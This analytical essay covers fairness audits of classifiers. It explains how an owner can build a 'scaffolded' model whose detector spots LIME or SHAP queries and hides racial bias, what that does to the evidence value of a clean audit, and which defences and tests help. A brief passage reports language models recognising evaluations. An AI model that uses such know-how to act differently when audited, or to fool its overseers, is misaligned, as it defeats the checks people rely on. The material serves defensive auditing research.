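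Studies of discrimination by people face the same problem. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) discusses prosecutors who decide whether to charge an arrested person. There, overlap means that every case has a "twin" that is identical except for the person's stated race. If only some cases have twins, researchers can study those cases alone, but the effect of race among them may differ substantially from its effect across all cases.

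Overlap becomes harder to achieve as the number of recorded features grows. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) examines a strict version, in which each group has probability at least $\eta$ for every combination of the other features. No classifier can then predict the group from those features with an accuracy above $1-\eta$. If a classifier predicts race from the other columns with 97% accuracy, an auditor can therefore conclude that strict overlap with $\eta=0.05$ fails. The paper also shows that strict overlap can hold as features accumulate only if each new one adds, on average, almost no information about the group. A table with a hundred social and economic features is unlikely to meet that condition.

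Some philosophers think the problem is not only a shortage of data. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) discusses the argument that the separate effect of race may not be well defined, because race is so closely tied to socioeconomic status and perhaps partly defined by social hierarchy. On that view, it would be a mistake to demand that auditors always determine whether a model used race or neighbourhood.

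The distinction still matters in practice, because the two models would treat the first applicant to move out of the segregated neighbourhood differently. A lender may also have to give a different justification for using neighbourhood than for using race.

Overlap also limits what a scaffolded classifier can hide. If a query changes only an applicant's race and the result matches a real applicant, the classifier must give the query the same answer it gives that real applicant. Without such matches, the auditor can separate the effect of race from that of neighbourhood only with off-distribution queries, and a dishonest owner can have $\psi$ answer those.

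## How much a clean result counts as evidence

A clean result is evidence that a model is fair only if fair models produce clean results more often than biased ones do. The scaffolded classifier threatens to remove that difference. The argument has four premises:

1. Perturbation tests send the model off-distribution inputs.
2. A model can recognise those inputs and answer them differently.
3. The model's owner may have a reason to exploit this.
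4. Nothing else in the audit would reveal the switch.

If all four are true, a model with concealed bias is about as likely to pass as a fair one, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is fair.

### Which premises the experiments support

Experiments on tabular data support the claims that the tests use off-distribution inputs and that a model can recognise them. Carmichael and Scheirer's detectors were nearly perfect against LIME but less accurate against SHAP. Both claims can fail when a table's columns are nearly independent, because spliced inputs then look like real cases, or when the explainer is designed to generate realistic queries, as some newer ones are.

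Slack and colleagues assume a lender with a reason to deceive its auditor, but no experiment can show that a particular lender has one. An auditor who can only run SHAP through a query interface has little else that might reveal the switch. Access to the source code would help. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that code review could in principle detect explicit attacks on explanation methods. Statistical tests and records of real decisions may also expose a switch.

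### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose auditors test 1,000 models, 200 of which are biased. The test gives a clean result for 95% of the fair models and for 5% of the biased models whose owners don't conceal the bias. These rates are assumptions, since nobody knows the real ones.

If no owner conceals bias, 760 fair models and 10 biased ones pass, so a model that passes has a 1.3% chance of being biased (10 in 770), down from 20% before the test. Now suppose that half of the owners of biased models conceal the bias and that concealment succeeds in 90% of audits. Then 90 of the 100 models with concealed bias pass, along with 5 of the other 100 biased models, so 95 of the 855 models that pass are biased, or 11%. If all owners of biased models conceal the bias, the figure is 180 of 940, or 19%, and passing the test is almost no evidence that a model is fair.

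In general, let $b$ be the share of models that are biased, $c$ the share of biased owners who conceal, $s$ their success rate per audit, and $q$ and $r$ the rates of clean results for openly biased and fair models. Then

$$P(\text{biased}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{b\,m}{b\,m+(1-b)\,r},\qquad m=(1-c)\,q+c\,s.$$

| Biased owners who conceal | Chance of bias after a clean result | Chance of bias after a result that flags race |
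|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3% | 83% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 81% |
| 50% | 11% | 72% |
| all | 19% | 33% |

Even rare concealment makes a clean result much weaker evidence. When only one in ten owners of biased models conceals the bias, 18 of the 27 biased models that pass have concealed bias, and a model that passes is more than twice as likely to be biased as it would be with no concealment.

Repeating the test adds limited evidence. If every owner of a biased model conceals the bias, ten clean results would lower the chance of bias only to 13%, even if the ten audits were independent. They would not be independent, because the same detector would screen the same kind of query each time. A different kind of check, such as a code review, would help more. If the review caught 80% of the concealed models that pass the test and wrongly flagged no fair ones, biased models would make up only 36 of the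 remaining 796 clean results, or 4.5%.

### Success per case and success per audit

The 90% in the calculation is the chance that the classifier gets through a whole audit. The published experiments instead measured the share of individual cases in which the explainer failed to rank the sensitive feature first. An auditor has to convert that share into a chance of passing the audit, and the conversion depends on how many explanations the auditor reads and what counts as a failure.

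In the one-feature SHAP experiment on COMPAS, the concealed model would pass only about 17% of the time if the auditor read ten explanations and failed it whenever race came first in any of them. But this rule would also fail 40% of fair models if race came first by mistake in 5% of their explanations. At these rates, and if every owner of a biased model concealed the bias, a clean result would leave a 7% chance of bias, which is much better than 19%.

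Many auditors would look at an average instead. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the usual practice of averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over all cases and discarding the features with small averages. The paper's intuition is that a feature is safe to discard if it does not influence the outputs on the data the model actually receives.

In a scaffolded classifier, a feature with a small average attribution can still have a large influence. Suppose a model has seven features. Its innocuous part copies a column that is 0 or 1 equally often, and its biased part uses only race and disagrees with the innocuous part on half of the real cases. If the detector flags every query except the real case, race gets an attribution of size 1/7 when the two parts disagree and zero when they agree, so its average size is about 0.07. The five features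 that neither part uses get the same average, and the innocuous column gets about 0.43. An auditor who discards features with small averages would discard race, although it determines every real decision.

### Results that incriminate the model

Concealment weakens a clean result more than one that flags race. An owner gains nothing by making a fair model look biased, so deception reduces the number of biased models the test flags without increasing the number of fair models it flags. A result that flags race therefore remains evidence of bias even when every owner of a biased model conceals the bias. In the table, such a result still raises the chance of bias from 20% to 33%.

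The rise is small because 40 of the 60 flagged models are fair. If the test flagged 15% of fair models instead of 5%, it would flag 120 fair models along with the same 20 biased ones. A flagged model would then have only a 14% chance of being biased, which is lower than before the test. A flag is evidence of bias only if the test flags concealed models more often than fair ones.

Poor extrapolation, as in Hooker and Mentch's random forest, is one cause of false alarms. Borgonovo and colleagues state that such errors appear in all non-trivial approaches to measuring a feature's importance. The risk depends on the type of model, however. For a linear regression, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that shuffling feature $j$ among the cases raises the total squared error by an average of

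$$2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient. A feature with a coefficient of zero therefore raises no alarm on average, however closely it is correlated with the others. Random forests and neural networks have no such protection.

A false alarm is also easier to correct than a false clearance. An honest lender whose model fails an audit has a strong reason to help the auditor find out why, but nobody is likely to reopen an audit that a model passed.

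### Motive, legal risk and an unrealistic model

The share of owners who try to hide a bias from these tests is probably well below one half. A lender whose model has picked up a racial bias from old loan records may not know about it, and an owner can't set out to hide a bias it hasn't noticed. Perturbation tests remain useful for finding this kind of unintended bias. But the share of owners who conceal bias could rise if a clean SHAP result became a condition of approval, because more of them would have a reason to obtain one dishonestly.

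A second version of the objection is that a dishonest owner doesn't need a detector, because simpler choices can influence the explanation. Bordt and colleagues list four: the explainer, its settings, the exact shape of the classifier, and the reference data. For one person in US census data, SHAP gave age a large share of the importance, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, gave capital gain the largest share. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain them quite differently even for a patient on whom they agreed.

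The reference data can affect the result as much as the model does. In the first SHAP example, race received a share of 0.5 for the invented defendant because one of the two background cases was white. If both had been African-American, no query would have changed race and its share would have been zero, even though the model used only race. This makes scaffolded classifiers less likely, but it does not make clean results more trustworthy. An auditor who runs the explainer with their own choice of background data takes three of the four choices away from the owner. The owner still chooses the form of the classifier, which is the choice a scaffolded classifier exploits.

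Legal risk is a more serious deterrent. A detector is hard to pass off as an accident, because its code and its training data, real cases mixed with perturbed copies, would be strong evidence of intent. A lender that might have defended an unexplained racial gap would have no defence for the detector. But legal risk deters the owner only if they expect somebody to look. Volkswagen took such a risk with its defeat device, though one case can't show how often large firms do. Even someone with access to the code might not find a detector. Bordt and colleagues think that examining a system built by a large team might be very difficult or impossible in practice, because it would take a great deal of staff and money.

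The biased model in the original experiments uses only race or gender. Slack and colleagues give its demographic parity ratio, which compares the groups' rates of favourable decisions, as 0, the worst possible value. Any auditor who compared decisions by race would notice this at once, regardless of SHAP's output, so the premise that nothing else would reveal the bias is false for this model.

It is more plausible for a lender whose model produces a modest gap that income might explain. Auditors turn to explainers in that situation, but Slack and colleagues did not test it. Part of their evidence still applies, because the detector never uses the biased model's outputs and so would be just as accurate with a subtler bias in the model. The success rate of the deception could differ, though.

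### Developers and opposed parties

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, in which the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. Debugging and scientific research are cooperative, and a company's work with doctors on a system for detecting skin cancer is largely so. Explaining a loan refusal is adversarial, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision and the bank wants to leave no grounds for that.

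The first row of the table applies to a developer who runs SHAP on a model they have just trained, and there a clean result lowers the chance of bias to 1.3%. A regulator who gets the same SHAP output for a bank's model can't assume that row applies. The choice of row depends on whose interests are at stake, which may not match company boundaries. A bank's own risk department is in much the same position as a regulator if it is checking a model from an outside vendor that wants the sale.

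Opposed parties can move closer to cooperation when they deal with each other repeatedly. Bordt and colleagues point out that people who expect to keep giving explanations have a reason to give correct ones, because they lose trust if they are caught in a false one. This requires a recipient who can test the explanations. A supervisor who returns to the same bank every year might be able to, but a single rejected applicant generally can't.

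Bordt and colleagues advise that, in adversarial settings, an examiner who can query the system should ignore the owner's explanations and test the decisions directly, using reference data the examiner chooses. This is sound advice against invented or carefully selected explanations, but it works against a scaffolded classifier only if the reference cases look real.

Language models can show signs of recognising evaluations even when nobody set out to build a detector into them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason in writing about how they will be graded. OpenAI cautions in the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should interpret such a result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

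### Limits that hold for honest models

A share near zero can mislead even without deception. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites medical researchers who computed Shapley values for the eligibility criteria of cancer trials. The researchers took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference is not valid in general.

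A feature can get a share of zero even when the model depends on it. Suppose a model takes the percentage of a community's population that is white and divides it by 100, and its average output over the background data is 0.5. For a community that is exactly 50% white, the percentage gets a share of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although any change in it would change the output. In this example, the explanations for other communities would reveal the dependence. The theorem shows more generally that such a model exists for any case the user might pick.

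The theorem covers methods with two properties. The shares must add up to the prediction minus the background average, as local accuracy requires, and if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's share must depend only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. A user wants to decide from the attribution alone whether the output near a case responds to a feature. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all the models that do respond, that the user detects it, and let specificity be the lowest probability, over all those that don't, that the user clears the model. Then

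$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which is the best combination the bound allows. For any behaviour near the case and any chosen share, the proof constructs a model with both. It keeps the outputs near the case fixed and adjusts those further away, where SHAP draws its background values, until the model produces that share.

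The theorem applies only if the class of possible models is flexible enough to contain these constructions, which is true of reasonably large neural networks, and the feature takes more than a few values. It therefore applies to the percentage of white residents in Communities and Crime, but not directly to race recorded as 0 or 1. The theorem also describes the worst case, and models that mislead the user may be rare in practice.

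Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten ordinary networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approvals. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output would change. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data sets but not on images. SHAP may do better on larger changes, such as when an auditor asks what would happen if an applicant's recorded race were different.

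Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly about the change of interest. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the auditor wants to know whether it ever moves by 0.01 or more as the feature rises by up to 0.05. By their formula, each randomly placed query has at least a 40% chance of revealing such a movement, so five queries have at least a 92% chance. Reaching the same probability for ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 queries. The guarantee holds only if the output can't jump between neighbouring inputs. A scaffolded classifier's output can jump wherever its detector's classification changes, so an auditor can't rely on the guarantee when the owner may be dishonest.

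Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, measure how much a single explanation reveals about the whole model. They start with all the models of some type that give a case the same output, then keep only those that also give it the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less able, as a group, to fit random labels on other cases. SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth if there are enough other cases, but uninformative for trees of unlimited depth.

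A case's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can enclose any finite number of other cases in tiny regions that contain no such inputs, and give each region any output without changing the explanation. This proof assumes continuous features, for which two cases practically never share an exact value. It doesn't carry over directly to a loan table with a gender column, where a large share of the applicants have the same value.

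Günther and colleagues stress that their results hold for well-meaning developers as well as dishonest ones, and that collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative. They find it hard to imagine such explanations being suitable for audits in their current form, unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar cases. An auditor would learn more from the same SHAP values if they came from a tree with three levels than if they came from a deep one. But the auditor would have to verify the depth, because a dishonest owner could misstate it.

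*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* draws the stronger conclusion that methods of this kind cannot certify that a model is fair. That is correct if a certificate must hold for every possible model, but a test that can't certify fairness can still be useful, as when a clean result lowered the chance of bias from 20% to 1.3%. That calculation used average rates of clean results over the models that auditors actually meet, which worst-case theorems don't provide. An auditor can estimate the rates for honest models by running the same test on models whose use of the sensitive feature is already known.

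## Explainers whose queries resemble real data

A scaffolded classifier needs a detector that can distinguish an explainer's queries from real cases, so one defence is to send queries that look real. Sarpong and Commey propose doing this by constraining the queries to the data manifold. Several explainers try to do so, and their success depends on how closely their queries match the data and on whether the classifier's owner has trained a detector against them.

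### A limit on every detector

Suppose real cases follow a distribution $P$ and queries follow a distribution $Q$. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

A detector that judges one input at a time flags some set $A$ of inputs as queries. It is right about a share $1-P(A)$ of the real cases and a share $Q(A)$ of the queries. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares, is

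$$\tfrac12\bigl[1-P(A)+Q(A)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl[Q(A)-P(A)\bigr]\le\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

A detector reaches this limit if it flags exactly the inputs that are more probable under $Q$ than under $P$. A detector that guesses randomly on some inputs can't exceed the limit, because its performance is an average over detectors that each flag a fixed set $A$.

In the earlier invented data set, ten pairs of yes/no columns always agree in real cases. At least one pair disagrees in 99.9% of LIME's copies, so the distance is 0.999 and a detector can be almost perfect. If a better generator made each pair agree 99% of the time, all ten pairs would agree in 90.4% of its copies, the distance would be 0.096, and no detector could exceed a balanced accuracy of 55%. With fifty pairs, or a hundred columns, the same 1% error rate would give a distance of 0.395 and a limit of 70%, because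 small errors add up over many columns.

The same inequality limits what the owner can gain by moving the detector's threshold. Because $Q(A)\le P(A)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, a distance of 0.1 means that an owner who uses the innocent model for 90% of the queries must also use it for at least 80% of the real cases. This would remove most of the intended discrimination.

If a detector has balanced accuracy $a$, the same bound implies that the distance is at least $2a-1$. Carmichael and Scheirer's detectors imply a distance of at least 0.98 for LIME's queries and between 0.42 and 0.70 for SHAP's, depending on the data set.

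The bound doesn't cover queries that the owner judges together. A scaffolded classifier tests one input at a time, but a provider that logs its customers' requests can examine many at once. In the ten-pair example, each query has a 9.6% chance of containing a broken pair, so fifty queries from one account have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one. Even a perfect generator may not hide the explainer if hundreds of queries in a row describe variations on one applicant.

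An auditor also can't calculate the distance for a real table, because nobody knows $P$ exactly. Even if a detector trained by the auditor fails, the owner may find a better one. The most useful experiments are therefore those in which the adversary trained a detector on the new explainer's queries.

### Realistic copies for LIME

*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) replaces LIME's noise with a generative adversarial network. One network generates table rows while a second learns to distinguish them from real rows, and each improves against the other. The generator receives the categorical values of the case to explain, so its rows stay close to that case. The second network then filters out the least realistic rows. The method needs real data, and both networks must be trained before the first explanation.

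The new method was tested against scaffolded classifiers on the three usual data sets. Ordinary LIME never ranked the sensitive feature first. Against a detector trained on LIME's perturbed copies, the new method ranked it first in 99.9% of COMPAS cases, 60.8% of German Credit cases and 7.0% of Communities and Crime cases. When the adversary had access to the generator and trained the detector on its output, the figures were 84.3%, 28.8% and 6.2%. The method therefore remained effective on COMPAS but lost about half of its effect on German Credit.

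The result for Communities and Crime looks better when lower-ranked features are counted. Even against the adapted detector, the new method with its filter ranked the sensitive feature among the top ten of a hundred for 83% of communities. Without the filter, the figure was only 11%, and for ordinary LIME it was 9%, about what chance would give. The paper describes the adversary as having the generator but doesn't mention training the detector on filtered rows, so an owner who did that might hide the feature better.

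Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three other generators, and called the resulting explainers gLIME and gSHAP:

- A forest of random trees describes the data. The generator follows a random path down a tree, sets feature values along the way, and draws the remaining features independently from the cases that ended at the same leaf.
- A radial basis function network covers the data with bell-shaped clusters, and the generator draws new cases from them.
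- A variational autoencoder compresses a case into a few numbers and rebuilds it. Randomly switching off parts of the rebuilding network gives a slightly different case each time.

The table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first when the researchers trained the detector with the same type of generator the explainer used. "Two" means the innocent model used two unrelated features instead of one. IME is a sampling method described below, and gIME is its generator-based version.

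| Explainer | COMPAS | COMPAS, two | German Credit | Communities and Crime | Communities and Crime, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gLIME, trees | 100% | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| gLIME, radial basis | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gLIME, autoencoder | 49% | 32% | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| SHAP | 43% | 33% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| gSHAP, trees | 20% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| gSHAP, radial basis | 10% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
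| gSHAP, autoencoder | 21% | 53% | 25% | 16% | 4% |
| IME | 77% | 94% | 67% | 8% | 57% |
| gIME, trees | 75% | 76% | 64% | 0% | 9% |
| gIME, autoencoder | 46% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

The tree generator made LIME very robust on COMPAS and German Credit. The radial basis generator looked just as good against a detector trained on LIME's ordinary perturbed copies, scoring 100% on both data sets, but it fell to 0% on both when the detector was trained on the generator's own output. Testing only against the first detector would have missed this weakness.

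Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that the autoencoder made LIME less robust, and suspect that badly chosen parameters were the cause. The difference was largest when the detector had been trained on data that didn't come from the autoencoder. On COMPAS with two unrelated features and a detector trained on tree-generated cases, ordinary LIME ranked race first for 99.7% of defendants, while the autoencoder version did so for 3.6%. When the detector and explainer used the same generator, the autoencoder version did as well as LIME or better.

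That 99.7% also shows that a detector trained on realistic queries can miss LIME's crude noise. But running ordinary LIME as well won't reliably catch a prepared owner. With one unrelated feature, ordinary LIME ranked race first for only 5% of defendants, and the detectors that Saito and colleagues trained on their generator's output fooled it every time.

### Why Communities and Crime is harder

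No version of gLIME did well on Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja blame the strong dependence between its features, many of which are shares of the same population and must add up to one. A tree generator that draws some features independently could produce a community that is 70% white and 45% Asian. A detector can learn to recognize such impossible communities even if the generator never learns that the shares must add up to one.

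Detection may not be the whole explanation, however. When the researchers trained the detector on the autoencoder's output, it missed so many of LIME's copies that ordinary LIME ranked the sensitive feature first for 99% of communities. Tree-based gLIME, applied to a classifier with a detector trained the same way, ranked it first for none. That detector is unlikely to have missed LIME's noise but caught gLIME's more realistic copies. It seems more likely that gLIME has trouble singling out the sensitive feature on these data even when nothing is hidden.

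Correlation between features would explain this. LIME varies each feature separately, so the one feature the biased model uses stands out. In realistic copies, the share of white residents rises and falls with dozens of other features, and a regression can spread the importance among them. Saito and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their method usually ranked the sensitive feature in the top ten but seldom first. Running gLIME on the biased model without its scaffolding would show how much of the failure is due to the detector.

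### What it costs the owner to defeat gLIME

An owner can respond to realistic queries by requiring the detector to be more certain that an input is real before using the biased model. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested this on COMPAS by varying the detector's confidence threshold. At the standard threshold of 0.5, with a detector trained on tree-generated copies, the biased model decided 54% of real cases and gLIME ranked race first for 75% of defendants. (The first experiment had given 100%, so results vary between runs.) At 0.6, gLIME never ranked race first, but the biased model decided only 28% of cases.

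If the innocent model agrees with the biased one on half of the remaining cases, fidelity is about 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The owner has escaped detection by giving up most of the discrimination. The other 28% of defendants still get a decision based on race alone, so the defence reduces the harm but does not reveal it.

### SHAP undoes some of the generator's work

gSHAP's results in the table are less encouraging. With one unrelated feature, the tree version did worse than ordinary SHAP on all three data sets once the detector had trained on the same generator. This is probably because SHAP still mixes the generated people's feature values with the applicant's, which can make the result implausible again, whereas gLIME sends the generated cases to the model unaltered.

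Counting all cases somewhat understates gSHAP's performance, because its detector sent more than half of the real COMPAS defendants to the innocent model. For those defendants, an explanation that names the innocent model's feature is correct. A second experiment counted only defendants whose cases the biased model had decided, and by this measure the generator helped. With one unrelated feature, tree-based gSHAP ranked race first for 42% of these defendants, against 25% for ordinary SHAP. With two unrelated features, the figures were 77% and 41%.

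### IME

IME, an older way of estimating Shapley values, was the most robust explainer in these tests without any new generator. To measure a feature's contribution, it draws a random ordering of the features and a random case from the training data. It then builds two inputs. Both take the features before it in the ordering from the applicant and the features after it from the training case. The feature being measured comes from the applicant in one input and from the training case in the other. Its contribution is the average difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs over many draws.

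Although these inputs are also splices, IME's background data and random orderings help explain its robustness. IME uses real people as its background, whereas SHAP in these experiments used cluster centres, which may not match any real person. IME's random orderings also produce many inputs that are close to a real case. With seven features, three queries in seven are either a real case or differ from one in a single value, which makes them hard to recognise. With a hundred features, only three in a hundred are that close. This may partly explain why IME did so much worse on Communities and Crime, where it ranked the sensitive feature first for only 8% of cases in the one-feature version.

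IME's main drawback is the number of queries it needs. For one explanation of a neural network, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja needed about 16,000 samples on COMPAS and 144,000 on Communities and Crime, and each sample takes two runs of the model. Filling in values from the tree generator reduced the number of samples by 28% to 51%, with somewhat larger errors. But gIME was no more robust than IME in most of the matched tests, and the tree version was clearly worse on Communities and Crime. An auditor who can run enough queries for IME therefore has little reason to add a generator.

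### Choosing or discarding splices

Other methods keep SHAP's splices but use only some of them, or give some more weight. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to background cases that resemble the applicant:

$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_b w_b\,f(x_S,b_{\bar S})}{\sum_b w_b},\qquad w_b=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S},b_{\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

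Combining feature values from two similar people usually gives a plausible third person. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and a very large $\sigma$ gives ordinary SHAP. Changing $\sigma$ only reweights the same outputs, so an auditor can plot the attributions over a range of bandwidths without new queries.

The researchers trained two kinds of detector on the splices and found that both did significantly worse when the neighbourhood was small. They also tested a scaffolded classifier on COMPAS, though with only ten defendants. The unrelated column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race got a larger relative share of the attribution than under ordinary SHAP.

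A small neighbourhood has drawbacks even if the owner is honest. The estimates become unstable for unusual applicants, who have few neighbours, and distances become less informative as the number of features grows. The shares also shrink. If a model uses only race and 95% of the weight falls on people of the applicant's race, the shares add up to 0.05, so an auditor has to compare them with one another and not with ordinary SHAP values.

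In ManifoldShap, Taufiq and colleagues keep only the splices that fall inside an estimated region $\mathcal Z$ of realistic inputs. The auditor has to train a classifier to recognise this region, but needs no more model queries than for ordinary SHAP. The method guarantees that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal Z$, their averages $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\delta$, however differently the models behave outside $\mathcal Z$.

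If a scaffolded classifier uses its biased model throughout $\mathcal Z$, ManifoldShap gives it the same shares as the biased model alone. But the auditor and the owner will rarely draw the boundary in the same place. Suppose that, for every set of kept features, up to 10% of the splices the auditor retains are sent to the innocent model. For a model that outputs 0 or 1, each $v(S)$ can then be wrong by up to 0.1, and each feature's share by up to 0.2. Errors of this size would not hide a large share for race, but they might hide a small one.

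Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on 500 held-out cases each from COMPAS and from Communities and Crime. It ranked race first for most cases in both datasets and never ranked an unrelated column first. But their classifiers switched models at the edge of the same region $\mathcal Z$ that ManifoldShap used. The test therefore shows how the method performs when the auditor knows the owner's boundary, which the guarantee already covers, but gives little evidence about how it performs when the owner uses a tighter one.

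In a simulation with two correlated features, the researchers altered a model only outside a region that contained 99.9% of the data. In more than half of the cases, ordinary Shapley values then gave the top rank to a feature that the original model ignored. ManifoldShap did so in about 10%. Enlarging the region makes ManifoldShap behave more like ordinary SHAP and weakens the protection. Shrinking it discards more of the spliced inputs used to separate one feature's effect from another's.

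### Sending only real cases

Frye and colleagues developed two ways to estimate conditional Shapley values, one of which sends the model no artificial inputs. The other uses a variational autoencoder to generate the missing features from the ones the calculation keeps. The auditor can reuse this generator for other models trained on the same data, but its outputs are still synthetic queries that a detector may recognise.

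The second method sends real cases to the model and records the outputs. It then trains a surrogate $g$ to predict those outputs when some of the features are hidden, by minimising the average of

$$\bigl|f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr|^2$$

over real cases $x$ and random sets $S$ of visible features. The best possible surrogate gives exactly the conditional average that the Shapley formula needs. If the auditor has a fresh sample of real cases, $P$ and $Q$ are the same and a detector that sees one input at a time can do no better than toss a coin.

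The auditor has to train a new surrogate for every model, though Frye and colleagues needed about a tenth as many model runs for it as for the generator. The surrogate was also more accurate. On survey data about drug use, with ten yes/no features, its error was 0.0441, compared with 0.0536 for the generator and 0.0634 for ordinary splicing. The lowest achievable error, which the researchers could calculate by counting, was 0.0436.

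They did not test the surrogate against a scaffolded classifier. Taufiq and colleagues did, and found that it ranked a column correlated with race first more often than race itself. Real queries prevent the detector from interfering, but they don't remove the effect of correlated columns or the surrogate's own errors.

### Different explanations for honest models

Changing an explainer's queries can change its explanation even when the model isn't designed to fool it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compared the original and tree-based explainers on four ordinary COMPAS classifiers. LIME's coefficients changed by an average of 0.08 to 0.12 per feature, SHAP's shares by 0.01 to 0.03, and IME's by 0.01 to 0.02.

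LIME changes more because it fits a straight line to the model's outputs, and the best line depends on where the copies lie. Suppose an honest model's risk score is the square of the number of prior convictions. The best line has a slope of 2 if the copies are spread evenly from 0 to 2 convictions, but 10 if they are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The tree generator draws copies from the whole data set and relies on LIME's weights to favour the nearby ones, so it can easily shift the line. SHAP's shares are more constrained because local accuracy fixes their total, which hardly changes if the generated background resembles the original one.

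An explanation can differ from LIME's without being worse. Saito and colleagues checked how often the model gave the same answer to cases that shared the features an explanation had named. Their method scored 73% on COMPAS (LIME scored 71%), 78% on German Credit (LIME 75%) and 81% on Communities and Crime (LIME 83%). Still, an auditor can't use the same threshold for LIME and gLIME, because a coefficient of 0.1 for race may be common under one and unusual under the other for models that aren't built to fool the explainer.

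### Newer explainers

More recent proposals were mostly designed for other purposes. Chauhan and colleagues proposed *SHLIME*, which multiplies LIME and SHAP scores. It ranked race correctly in over 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and that share then declined gradually. But the researchers used detectors built for LIME and for SHAP, and left a detector built for the combination to future work. *ABLE* (2025) lists several LIME variants with improved sampling, including GLIME, CALIME and USLIME. It describes a useful local explanation as stable under small changes and faithful to the model near the case, but neither property requires queries that a detector would miss.

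Users may prefer explainers that make less realistic queries. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared versions of the Shapley value, including one that draws each missing feature separately and so produces more impossible combinations than ordinary SHAP. The analysts in the study rated that version the clearest. A company that chooses its explainer by how well staff understand the output could end up with the one that is easiest to fool.

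### What a clean result adds

How much a clean result lowers the chance of bias depends heavily on the data. Suppose again that 20% of models are biased and every owner of a biased model conceals it. An auditor reads ten IME explanations and fails the model if race comes first in at least five. On COMPAS, where IME ranked race first for 77% of cases, about 1.3% of the concealed models pass. If race comes first by mistake in 5% of explanations of fair models, practically all fair models pass, and a clean result lowers the chance of bias from 20% to about 0.3%. On Communities and Crime, where IME ranked race first for 8% of cases, nearly every concealed model passes and the chance of bias stays at 20%.

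The COMPAS figure is optimistic because it treats the ten explanations as independent and assumes a biased model that uses only race. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja did find that, with stricter thresholds, race still ranked first in IME's explanations often enough to warn a regulator. But an auditor can't tell from the explainer's name which of the two situations applies. The safest way to find out is to build a scaffolded classifier from the same kind of data, train its detector on the explainer's own queries, and count how often the sensitive feature still ranks first. This requires a sample of real cases, which the generators need anyway. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

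## Statistical tests for a hidden switch

An auditor can use realistic queries to evade a detector, or send unrealistic ones and look for signs that the detector has flagged them. Where its biased and innocent models disagree, a scaffolded classifier gives conflicting answers to a real case and a slightly altered copy of it. Carmichael and Scheirer built a test that checks for these conflicts using only the model's final decisions and a sample of real cases that the auditor has collected.

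### Scoring an answer against its neighbours

The test looks for conditional anomalies, which are answers that are unusual for the input that produced them. "High risk" is a common answer on COMPAS, but it is surprising if the model rates every similar defendant as low risk. The scoring method is called KNN-CAD, for k-nearest neighbours conditional anomaly detector. It first records the model's answers to the auditor's real cases. To judge a new answer, it finds the $k$ real cases closest to the input (15 in the experiments) and sorts them by the answer the model gave them. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the distance to the furthest neighbour with the same answer as the new input, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the furthest neighbour with the other answer. The score is

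$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}.$$

A low score means the answer is surprising. If no neighbour received an answer, the method treats the distance for that answer as infinite. An answer therefore scores 1 if every neighbour shares it and 0 if none does.

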